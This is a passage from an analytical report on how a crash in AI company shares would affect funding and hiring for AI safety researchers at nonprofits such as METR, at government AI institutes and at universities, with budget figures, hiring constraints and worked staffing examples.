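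Nonprofits turned to Coefficient Giving, but its donors were also losing money, as Meta's shares lost more than 60% of their value in 2022. Coefficient Giving paused most new commitments in the area that included AI safety while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz had made their money in different industries, but both their fortunes shrank that year.

An AI crash would probably be less chaotic for grantees than FTX's collapse was in 2022. Falling share prices don't give creditors a claim on money that a solvent donor has already paid out, and a donor who loses half their fortune can still give from the rest. But a crash could affect more donors at once, because Anthropic's shares matter to more of the field's present and future donors than any single company's shares did in 2022.

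FTX also owned part of Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that FTX's estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for $884 million, though that sum appears to cover only the first and larger of two sales. Undiluted, the stake would have been worth about $120 billion at the offer price. Later share issues would have diluted it, but the creditors still gave up a huge gain because they needed cash. A donor who has promised grants and holds only shares could face a milder form of the same problem and have to sell at the bottom of the market or break the promises.

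Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads a nonprofit that funds research on wild animals' welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects medium-sized donors to matter more. Epoch AI's accounts suggest that the lesson is hard to apply. A nonprofit can ask many people for money, but if one donor gives $22.7 million and the next largest gives $600,000, it will still depend on the first.

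### Income from elsewhere

Foundations whose money doesn't come from AI are an obvious alternative source of funding. In October 2025 a group that included the MacArthur and Ford foundations announced $500 million over five years for work on AI and society. Much of that is likely to go to subjects such as jobs, education and democracy, and only some to preventing catastrophes, but a laid-off policy researcher might well find work in such a program.

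These foundations would also lose money in a crash, because technology companies make up a large part of any broad stock portfolio. If AI shares fell by half and other investments by 20%, as before, an endowment with 20% of its money in AI shares would lose 26%, which is a serious loss but much smaller than 44%.

Some nonprofits also sell their work. Epoch AI has advised the EU's AI Office, a British government department, an electricity research institute and several investment firms, and says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants. In a slump, governments and power companies would still need to understand AI. Investment firms might cut back, or they might pay more for an explanation of what went wrong. Epoch AI still gets most of its income from grants and donations, so fees would make up for only part of a cut in that funding.

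Auditing AI companies could be a newer source of income for nonprofits. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will have to come from the few people outside the labs who know how to examine a frontier model. If each company spent $5 million a year, the total would be $30 million, more than Coefficient Giving's October grant to Epoch AI.

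Fees like these depend more on a company's cash and obligations than on its share price. A lab whose shares had halved could still pay for an audit out of revenue, and would attract attention if it canceled one it had promised the White House. But the commitment is voluntary, and a lab in serious trouble could look for the cheapest auditor that met the minimum standards.

Nonprofits may not get much of the auditing work. The labs' choice of auditors and the fees are not yet public, and accounting and computer security firms are larger than the nonprofits and more used to such contracts. METR, which turns down gifts from lab employees, would presumably think hard before accepting payment from the labs to inspect them. If commercial firms win most of the contracts, the audits could still create jobs for laid-off safety researchers, but at firms whose customers are the labs.

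## What limits the number of people nonprofits can take on

Even a well-funded nonprofit might be unable to hire many laid-off researchers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally grow many times larger, but couldn't find enough people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports her remarks in Chinese, from an interview with Business Insider. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR had partly blamed a lack of money.

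Layoffs at AI companies would give METR more candidates, but it could still take on only as many as it could manage, support and equip.

### What a newcomer needs

Apart from money, nonprofits need four things to take on more people. Research leaders decide which questions a team should work on and notice when a project isn't making progress. Managers follow each person's work from week to week, and in a small organization they are often the same people as the research leaders. Operations staff handle recruitment, contracts and security. Researchers also need access to AI models and enough computing power to run experiments on them.

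The number of people an organization can add in a year is the smallest of these four quantities:

*B* / *w*, *m* × *s*, *o* and *a*

- *B* is the yearly money available for new staff, and *w* is the full yearly cost of each.
- *m* is the number of people who can lead or manage others, and *s* is how many more each could supervise.
- *o* is the number of newcomers that the operations staff can support.
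- *a* is the number for whom there is enough model access and computing power.

A bigger budget doesn't help an organization take on more people if its managers are already fully occupied, which seems to be common. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organizations were short of senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had funding. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Employers therefore looked for people who could work almost unsupervised from the start, and turned down promising candidates who couldn't. A few larger organizations had room for more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

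In an earlier round of 31 interviews, in the first half of 2024, organizations' hiring needs varied with their size. Those with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly, because the founders could manage them. Those with 10 to 30 staff were more eager to hire managers. A typical wish was for 50 experimenters, ten people to manage them, and one or two people with original ideas. These were employers' opinions about their own needs, and the employers disagreed about how those needs would change.

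Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, expected managers to become the most sought-after group within a year or two as AI takes over more of the coding. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that fast-growing organizations mainly ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. He said on another podcast, Into AI Safety, that the easiest way to build up the field was to produce more people with management skills.

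Operations staff are scarce too. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reported that the hardest people to find included chiefs of staff, who help a director run an organization, and people with policy experience. A spring 2026 review of what employers had published about hiring also singled out senior operations staff. Nonprofits can hire an accountant from any industry, but someone who runs a research program has to know the field.

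Weak operations can be expensive. In August 2026 METR disclosed that a thief had used a stolen access key to spend about $600,000 of its credits for AI models over three weeks before anyone noticed. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a very critical blog post, recounts the theft. An organization that hires faster than it improves its security will probably have more thefts like this.

Nonprofits depend partly on the labs for access and computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic would have to agree before any new METR hires could get the same access. Computing can also cost as much as employing a person. According to Ottenheimer, METR's investigation of one incident at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 in credits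 that OpenAI donated. A lab in financial trouble might provide less of either, although much safety research can use models that anyone can download or rent.

### An organization with six managers

Suppose a nonprofit has 30 technical staff, including six managers who each lead four people and could take on two more. If the nonprofit has enough operations staff and access, it can add 12 people. At $600,000 each, with all costs included, they would cost $7.2 million a year.

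The $600,000 figure would be far too high for most nonprofits, but it is realistic for one that pays like METR. Ottenheimer quotes a September 2026 METR job advertisement with a salary range of about $402,000 to $579,000. Benefits, payroll taxes, office space and computing are additional costs.

Now suppose two of the 12 newcomers are managers who can each lead a team of six. They take two of the 12 places but create 12 more, so the nonprofit can add 24 people instead of 12. The new managers will need time to learn how the organization works. If each can lead only three people in the first year, the nonprofit can add 18.

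| Case | People added | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No managers among the newcomers | 12 | $7.2 million |
| Two managers, each leading three people | 18 | $10.8 million |
| Two managers, each leading six people | 24 | $14.4 million |
| Two managers, but only $4 million for new staff | 6 | $3.6 million |

In the last case the nonprofit has money for only six people, so two extra managers don't raise the total. That could easily happen in a crash. If a donor with most of their wealth in AI shares gives 44% less, as in the earlier example, $7.2 million falls to the $4 million in this case. Experienced managers are therefore most valuable to an organization with money in reserve.

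The result also depends on how many people one manager can lead. One of the people who wrote the report on the 2024 interviews estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more hires. If each of the six managers in the example could lead ten people instead of six, the nonprofit would have room for 36 newcomers without hiring another manager. Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people under them, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Teams this large may work because many lab researchers need little guidance. If laid-off researchers needed only half as much supervision as the nonprofit's usual recruits, the six managers could take 24 of them instead of 12.

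### How fast METR has grown

Adding 12 technical staff to 30 would be 40% growth in a year. METR has grown more slowly than that, despite its reputation and high pay. It had about 20 people around October 2024, when it advertised for a Head of People to build up its recruitment. It had 31 in the September 2025 count of the field and 35 in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界.

That is average growth of a little under 40% a year since 2024, but most of it came early. If the 2025 estimate was right, METR grew by only four people, net of departures, in the ten months before the summer of 2026, even though its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says it was "investing heavily in hiring".

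METR seems to have grown faster in the fall. By November it had at least 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a research update from that month, credits two more researchers, Brian Goodrich and Nikola Jurkovic. The total was probably around 40, which would mean METR had doubled in size in two years.

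Between March and June, METR found these people by hiring researchers from top PhD programs, giving full-time jobs to some of its contractors, and recruiting an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, according to its next *Progress Report* (2026). It also looks for management skills when it recruits researchers, and in one advertisement it sought "an effective technical manager" who can judge other researchers' work and catch problems early. METR offers a budget for management coaching to those who still have to learn.

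Some of this growth comes from people moving between independent organizations, which doesn't enlarge the field. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, was at the nonprofit Redwood Research in January 2026 and on METR's technical staff by November. A METR recruiter wrote in an online discussion that only two or three of its employees had worked full time on technical safety before joining, and that METR tried not to pull people away from other good work. Another participant disagreed because they recognized about half the names on the staff list from earlier safety projects. A researcher who comes from a lab, as Josh Engels did, is a clearer gain for independent research.

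Some organizations grow faster than METR. Kidd said that FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, was doubling every year and that MATS had done so throughout its history. Doubling is easier for a small organization, and a training program like MATS can add fellows supervised by outside mentors. METR may also be unusually selective, because a mistake in one of its assessments of a lab would damage its reputation. But if an organization with METR's advantages needs two years to double, most nonprofits are unlikely to double in the months after a layoff.

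### What lab staff would bring

Experienced lab staff could ease the shortage of supervisors, since many could direct their own research and some have led larger teams than any at a typical nonprofit. They could also be easier to assess. In the 2025 interviews, employers put the most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Safety researchers at labs often write papers with people at nonprofits and know them socially, so an employer could find out within a day or two whether someone is good.

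A team that moved together would be even easier to absorb. If a lab closed a seven-person research group and all seven joined the same nonprofit, the nonprofit's director would need to manage only the group's leader. The team would also arrive with a research plan and habits of working together. It would still need computing power and possibly access to models that only its old employer has.

But a layoff might release fewer leaders than the labs' reputation suggests. If each lab manager led 15 people, laying off three whole teams would release 48 people, including three managers. In teams of six, the other 45 would need eight managers, so nonprofits would have to find five more or promote some of the researchers. Kidd also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. If nobody leaves a team that triples in a year, two thirds of its members have been there for less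 than a year. Some of them were senior elsewhere, but others had recently finished a fellowship.

The type of work matters too. MATS Research distinguishes people who explore new safety methods from engineers who build those methods into products. The engineers must ensure, for example, that a change that reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding. Their skills are valuable, but this work hardly exists outside AI companies. They might be very useful for building a nonprofit's testing software, or they might prefer a job at another technology company.

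Lab researchers may know little about running a small organization. A company gives its research teams a budget, recruiters, lawyers and chips. The head of such a team may never have asked a foundation for money or decided how many months of salaries to keep in the bank. Leading a nonprofit also tends to bring little more pay or status than doing research there, so some former managers may want to go back to their own experiments. A nonprofit with a good chief of staff could let them do that and still have them spend part of their time supervising others.

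Nonprofits would compete for the best of these people with AI auditors, which are already short of staff. Policymakers in several places want independent organizations to check whether AI companies follow the law, and a proposal in Massachusetts would give such organizations early access to models and the power to question the companies. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the necessary skills and that training more may take longer than many realize. Laid-off lab staff would need less training than almost anyone else. If auditors could pay them with fees from the labs, nonprofits that depend on donors might lose them.

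### The other applicants

Laid-off researchers would compete for jobs with the many people finishing AI safety research fellowships. The spring 2026 review expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026 alone. If the field grew at its recent rate, from about 1,100 people in September 2025 to 1,400 in late 2026, there were seven or eight new fellows for each new job. The true ratio is probably lower, because departures also create vacancies, some people complete more than one fellowship, and others go back to university. Competition would still be heavy, and the fellows have already passed a difficult selection, since many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

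Mid-career professionals are applying too. In interviews in 2026, 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side described a process that was frustrating for both groups. The professionals averaged about 15 years of experience in fields such as technology, law and government. One organization received 670 applications for one special projects job. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals eventually felt they couldn't keep trying.

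Employers nonetheless left jobs open for months. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, while others complained that applicants with impressive résumés did badly in trial work. Some applicants had used AI to tailor their résumés so closely to the job that they couldn't discuss the experience they listed. The interviews were too few to show how common any of this is, and people who had struggled may have been more eager to take part.

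Nonprofits can have too many applicants but too few suitable ones. If nobody is free to train newcomers, a nonprofit has to reject people who would be good after six months of help. It also has reason to fear a bad hire more than an unfilled position, since a weak researcher takes up a manager's time. More supervisors would therefore let nonprofits lower the entry requirement and hire more people.

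The effect of a layoff on fellowship graduates therefore depends on which jobs the former lab staff take. A researcher who fills an ordinary research job displaces another candidate, but one who becomes a manager with a team of six may create openings for several fellows, if there is money to pay them. Competition for junior jobs would probably increase either way, because labs that had stopped hiring would not take their usual share of graduates.

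AI could worsen the outlook for juniors. MATS Research found that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice bad design in the output. It also found that employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A laid-off senior researcher with enough AI agents might do work that once took a small team. Nonprofits would then need fewer managers but spend more on computing.

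Slow recruitment would be a serious problem after a layoff. Someone on an H-1B visa would have about 60 days to find a new sponsor and couldn't wait eight months for an offer. Some employers in the 2025 interviews suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does. Trials are hard to arrange for people who have jobs, but many laid-off researchers could start one the following week.

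### Larger organizations or more of them

If existing nonprofits can't grow quickly, laid-off researchers could start their own. In 2023, the founder of a young safety organization made a widely read case for starting more of them. He guessed, from his own hiring and what colleagues told him, that there were two to 20 times as many employable people as jobs, depending on how much training an employer would provide. He argued that existing organizations weren't growing fast enough to hire them. He also thought a failed organization would do little harm, since its staff would have learned something and could look for work at another.

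The usual objections were that the field lacked good research plans and people to mentor newcomers. He replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. He also noted that many capable mentors were in well-paid jobs at large labs, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. A layoff would change that, and would also make starting an organization less of a sacrifice, because the founders would have no lab salary to give up. But the argument that failure does little harm would be weaker in a slump, when a failed organization's staff would have fewer places to go.

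Employers' answers about hiring may understate the need for people who can found new organizations. In the 2024 interviews, few organizations wanted people whose main strength was inventing new lines of research. But most small safety organizations exist because one such person started them, and those organizations have little use for a second.

The 2023 proposal was to fund groups of up to five people for a year at $100,000 to $300,000 per person, including salaries, computing and office space, or at most $1.5 million per group. At $600,000 per person, five former lab staff would cost $3 million, though founders might accept much less. He also suggested that two to five people could work together for about six months before deciding whether to form a permanent organization. Several incubators help people do this, and Kidd counted about a dozen venture capital firms with an interest in AI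 safety. But investors want a product to sell, and a company that sells one to the labs would have a different relationship with them than a nonprofit would.

New organizations also need time from grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation supports. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide did this job for AI safety in early 2026, and they were already leaving promising projects unfunded for lack of time. A foundation could give an established nonprofit $7.2 million for 12 new staff after one review. To support the same 12 people in three new groups, it would have to judge three untested teams. Each group would then need its own bookkeeping and security, and would have to negotiate with the labs for the kind of access that METR took years to obtain.

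METR's history gives some idea of how long a new organization takes to grow. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, and two years later METR had about 20 people. A group founded in the month of a layoff might still be small when the labs began hiring again. Existing organizations can grow too fast. Redwood Research expanded quickly in its early years and later decided to shrink, though some of the people it trained went on to do good work elsewhere.

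A nonprofit could also take in a laid-off team as a largely separate unit, with its own leader and research plan, and let it become independent later, as the Alignment Research Center did with METR. The host would provide payroll, legal help and a name that donors already trust, so the team could start work within weeks. The host would also be responsible if the team ran out of money, so a cautious director might want a year's salaries in the bank before agreeing.

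## Government institutes and universities as employers

Government institutes and universities get most of their money from taxes, tuition fees and endowments, not from gifts by people who own AI shares, so they could keep hiring in a year when nonprofits have to stop. How many laid-off researchers they would hire depends on public budgets and on hiring rules that were mostly not written with AI specialists in mind.

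### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has the firmest budget of the government employers. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030, slightly less than the £66 million it had that year. DSIT meant this to maintain current operations. The plan left little room for growth, and inflation will reduce what the money can buy.

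A year later the government promised the institute another £120 million, without saying over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). If the government spreads the £120 million over four years, the institute's yearly budget will rise by half, to £90 million.

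If the institute spent half of that extra £30 million a year on staff who cost £200,000 each, including pensions and overheads, it could employ 75 more people, nearly twice METR's total staff. It could therefore hire all 28 researchers who left the labs for independent work in the earlier illustration of a hiring contraction.

The AI Security Institute did not seem to be rushing to hire, though. On November 23, 2026, a month after the announcement, its careers page listed no technical vacancies. The new money may not arrive until the next financial year, which starts in April.

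The AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. The September 2025 count of the field listed only 50 people at the institute, probably because the compiler included only some of its teams.

Most of the AI Security Institute's technical offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers whose skills don't fit a current opening. At the top level, nearly half the salary is a special allowance for technical staff, added to a civil service base of £74,605. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) converts the top salary to about $195,000 and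 reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages elsewhere.

The lab researcher in the earlier example had a $400,000 salary and $500,000 a year in equity, which is $705,000 more than the institute's best offer. If the lab's shares fell 60%, she would still earn $405,000 more than at the institute, and $250,000 more than at a nonprofit offering $350,000. After a crash, she might therefore be willing to join a well-paying nonprofit but not the government, though she might join the government if she were laid off.

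The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor visas, but other jobs are subject to civil service nationality rules. Security clearance is a bigger obstacle for people who live abroad. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Some jobs need no vetting, though the institute strongly prefers technical recruits who would qualify for the lowest level. Google DeepMind's safety researchers in London are the most natural recruits because they would not have to move and many have lived in Britain long enough.

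Applicants for technical jobs take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. One of the institute's job advertisements, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, asks for people who can stay at least 24 months, which would put off anyone planning to return to a lab as soon as hiring resumed.

In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, also said that rigid promotion rules can frustrate staff. He added that hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels, both meant to make hiring fairer, can make unusual technical talent harder to spot. The institute has responded by piloting a quicker approval process for some hires.

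### The US center and the cuts at NIST

The American counterpart is far smaller. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the fall of 2026, when the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, including $10 million for the center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more.

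IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates the center's budget at about $15 million, including a loan from another federal fund. It estimates that the center needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. If each technical employee costs $350,000 including overheads, as IFP estimates, the extra $12 million would pay for at most 34 people.

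IFP based that cost on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale and almost exactly what the British institute pays its best-paid technical staff. Special rules let the center pay senior scientists more. The citizenship requirement may exclude more people than pay does, because federal agencies can generally hire only US citizens and many lab researchers are foreign.

The center has supporters in both parties. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A bipartisan draft from the same month would authorize $100 million a year through 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, thought the center could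 "certainly benefit from more resources".

NIST's recent history might still discourage applicants. In early 2025 it dismissed 73 probationary employees, most of them recent hires, after news reports that it might cut about 500 jobs. Others resigned or retired early. Employees on probation have the least legal protection against dismissal, and a researcher who left a lab for NIST would be on probation for her first year or more.

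Congress later protected most science agencies from the deep cuts that the White House wanted for 2026. The administration's 2027 budget again proposed less money for standards work and more for AI, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The center could therefore grow while its parent agency, NIST, shrinks, and it might depend on NIST administrators who are losing colleagues.

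Its leadership has been unstable too. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director temporarily in charge (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A newcomer might not know who would be managing her in six months. The center had also stopped publishing its research, which would bother a researcher leaving a company to speak more freely.

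### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the European Union's AI Act. A fall in share prices wouldn't remove its legal duties, and it is expanding. In 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models had 71 people in August, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

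The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes 40 posts. Only some suit a technical researcher, because the office wants lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as specialists in model testing, interpretability and alignment. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard test. They start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. The Commission can also postpone or stop recruitment, depending on negotiations over the EU's budgets for 2027 and for 2028 to 2034.

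Applications closed on September 8, 2026. The Commission will fill posts from the resulting list as they come up, so a researcher who loses her job in early 2027 will be able to apply only if the office opens another call.

In the fall of 2025, salaries in the office's recent job advertisements ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes. Transformer reported that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. It also cited a budget estimate of €46.5 million and described political pressure to balance the staff among the 27 member states, although the European Commission (2026) says in a vacancy notice that it hires strictly on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality. At least two people had left the office that year for the British institute, which pays more and has fewer restrictions.

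### How a researcher joins a university

A university can take someone on in a permanent post, in a job paid by a grant, or as a visitor.

Permanent posts are the slowest to fill. In the United States, university departments usually advertise in the fall and interview in the winter for jobs that start the following summer or later, so someone laid off in February might have to wait about 18 months to start. Hiring committees also judge candidates largely on their publications, which hurts people whose best work is a company secret. A professor who took leave to work at an AI company can often return to her old post without applying.

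A professor with grant money can hire a researcher within a few months, without waiting for the yearly hiring cycle. These jobs end when the grant does, and they pay much less than jobs at AI companies. For example, in 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a 12-month research post at £45,505 to £51,241. A two-year post there paid nearly the same, about a third of the AI Security Institute's top salary, and required eligibility for the highest level of security vetting.

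Visiting positions can be the quickest to arrange, since they may need little more than a willing host and the department's approval. Many are unpaid or funded by an outside fellowship, so they don't help a researcher who needs a salary next month. The visitor gets colleagues, an academic affiliation and sometimes computing power. The arrangement suits a former lab employee who sold $10 million of shares before a crash, and it could also give someone with six months of severance pay a place to work while she applies for jobs.

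### What universities can afford

American universities were short of money well before AI shares fell. In the spring of 2025, Harvard, Stanford, MIT and the University of California froze or restricted hiring because they expected to lose federal funds. Congress largely preserved research funding for 2026, but the White House asked for cuts again for 2027, some of them deeper, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The final 2026 budgets did not become law until the end of January, four months into the fiscal year. A careful dean might delay hiring until the budget is settled, even if the university ends up losing nothing.

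Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios told lawmakers in July 2026 that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The pledged $5 billion is for using AI in science, so little of it may reach people who study the risks of AI.

British universities face a similar mismatch between research funding and permanent jobs. The national research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, and DSIT plans to raise UKRI's total budget from £8.8 billion in 2025/26 to almost £10 billion by 2029/30. Yet the head of the lecturers' union complained of "years of funding cuts, job losses and falling pay" in Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. A university can win a large AI grant while it cuts permanent staff, because the grant pays for a particular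 project, not the deficit. A laid-off researcher would find more temporary jobs there than permanent ones.

### The academics who went to industry

For more than a decade, AI researchers have been moving from universities to companies. According to Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, about 41% of people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011, and 42% took jobs in academia. By 2022, the shares were 71% and 20%. These figures cover all of AI, and the split among safety researchers may be different.

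Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas have both seen colleagues leave for AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they argue that this movement could deprive society of the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They point out that lab employees use models months ahead of anything the public has. At OpenAI, they write, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works. Outsiders without those tools see less of the technology and get less done.

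If they are right, a hiring contraction could help universities even if nobody returned from a company. Suppose 100 people finish doctorates relevant to safety in a year, and 70 of them would normally join a company. If companies hire half as many, 35 of them have to look elsewhere. Universities and institutes could recruit some of them more easily than a senior researcher with a mortgage and a large share grant. As with the managers that nonprofits need, the gain would be greater if a few people who left companies became professors, because each could train several students at a time.

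Former lab employees would bring government institutes and universities knowledge of how AI companies build and test their models, though they would need access to current systems to keep it up to date. Legal and economic research needs much less computing power than technical research, so policy researchers may find a university a better substitute for a lab than technical researchers do.

### Two ways a downturn could reach them

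A downturn would affect public employers mainly through the government's finances. A fall confined to AI shares would do limited damage, but one that grew into a recession would reduce tax revenue just as spending on the unemployed rose. Even the narrower fall would affect some places, such as California, which relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents' investment gains and helps fund the University of California.

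Public spending usually reacts to a downturn more slowly than donations do. The British government began its large spending cuts in 2010, two years after the banking crash. If something similar happened after an AI crash in 2027, the AI Security Institute could have a year or two to hire people whom nonprofits couldn't afford. Cutting the institute would also save little, because its planned £240 million over four years is about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget. A government would therefore close it because it had lost interest in AI risk, not to save money. A crash might cause that loss of interest by persuading ministers that AI had been overhyped.

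A downturn can hit universities sooner because many depend on investments, which now include a lot of technology shares. After the 2008 crash, Harvard's endowment lost more than a quarter of its value in a year, and the university slowed its hiring.

AI donors and companies also pay for some academic and government work directly. Coefficient Giving has given about $17 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and provided $55 million to start a technology policy center at Georgetown University. In 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing funds and software access to a group of 15 research institutions. Such sums are small for a university with a budget in the billions, but one safety group may rely on them for most of its salaries. Its staff could lose their jobs in an AI crash while the rest of the university carried on.

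Even a new government laboratory can be exposed to an AI downturn through its support from AI companies. The British government has promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits can't pay researchers' salaries, and the companies might try to withdraw them in a slump. The companies might instead find them easy to provide if they had unsold computing power.

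### Steady pay and slow procedures

Civil service pay doesn't fall with the stock market, and a four-year budget is reassuring to someone who has just lost a job. Job seekers turned to larger and more established employers when the pandemic began, and Florida's schools hired better teachers during recessions. AI institutes could benefit in the same way. On paper, the British institute's new funding, the American budget request and the European vacancies would together provide about 150 jobs, several times the 28 people in the earlier illustration.

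However, few of those jobs would be open to any one person. A Canadian laid off in San Francisco could apply only to the British institute, and might have to live in Britain for two years before qualifying for some of its work. An American could apply in London or Washington but not Brussels. The total also includes jobs for lawyers and administrators, and the American jobs depend on a budget Congress has yet to approve.

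Unlike the Florida schools, governments often stop hiring. President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025, when AI companies were growing fast. By the spring of 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than when the freeze began, MeriTalk reported. Politics caused that decline, and it shows that public employers can be short of staff during a boom and still be unable to hire.

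A hiring freeze or a long hiring procedure matters most to people who can't wait, such as foreign researchers who need a new visa sponsor. Their best chance may be a university where a professor already has a grant, since universities are exempt from the annual quota on H-1B visas. A government could help by approving jobs before layoffs happen, so that an institute could make offers within weeks. The British institute comes closest to being able to do this, with years of planned funding, flexible nationality rules and experience of hiring from labs, but it would need technical vacancies open when the layoffs came.

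| | Nonprofits | Government institutes | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Up to about $500,000 at METR, usually much less elsewhere | Up to about $195,000 in London and, for most staff, Washington; $55,000–$120,000 in Brussels | Often under $70,000 in short-term research jobs in Britain; more for professors |
| Hiring speed | A few weeks for a trial, up to eight months for some jobs | Usually several months, plus any security vetting | Weeks for some visitors, months for grant-paid jobs, up to 18 months for permanent posts |
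| Main source of money | Donors, many of whom own AI shares | Taxes | Public grants, tuition fees and endowments, with some money from AI companies and donors |
| Likely behavior in a downturn | Those with cash in reserve hire; the rest stop hiring or cut staff | Budgets hold for a year or two, then depend on politics; a freeze can come at any time | Permanent hiring slows early; grant-paid jobs continue until the grants run out |

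## Whether a researcher who moves becomes independent of the industry

A researcher can leave a frontier lab for a nonprofit, a university or a government institute and still have reasons to soften her criticism of the lab. The lab may help fund her new employer. She may own shares in it, have signed agreements that limit what she can say about it, or need its models and data for her work.

Suppose an evaluator leaves a lab with 20,000 vested shares, worth $2 million at the current price of $100 each. A lock-up prevents her from selling any of them for another four months. A nonprofit hires her at $350,000 a year and wants her first to assess whether the lab's newest model is safe to release, because nobody else at the nonprofit knows the lab's systems as well.

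### Who pays her employer

A researcher who moved to METR would not have her salary paid by a lab. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take gifts that frontier lab employees make or direct. This ban presumably covers grants an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund, but as worded it doesn't cover former employees. The rule was looser in an earlier fundraising appeal, when METR was open to gifts from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half its funding.

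According to METR's *Why donate?*, a wide range of independent donors keeps the organization's evaluations trustworthy. Some, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, have little to do with AI wealth. Others, such as Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are closer to the industry. A ban on gifts from AI company employees doesn't affect investors such as Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer.

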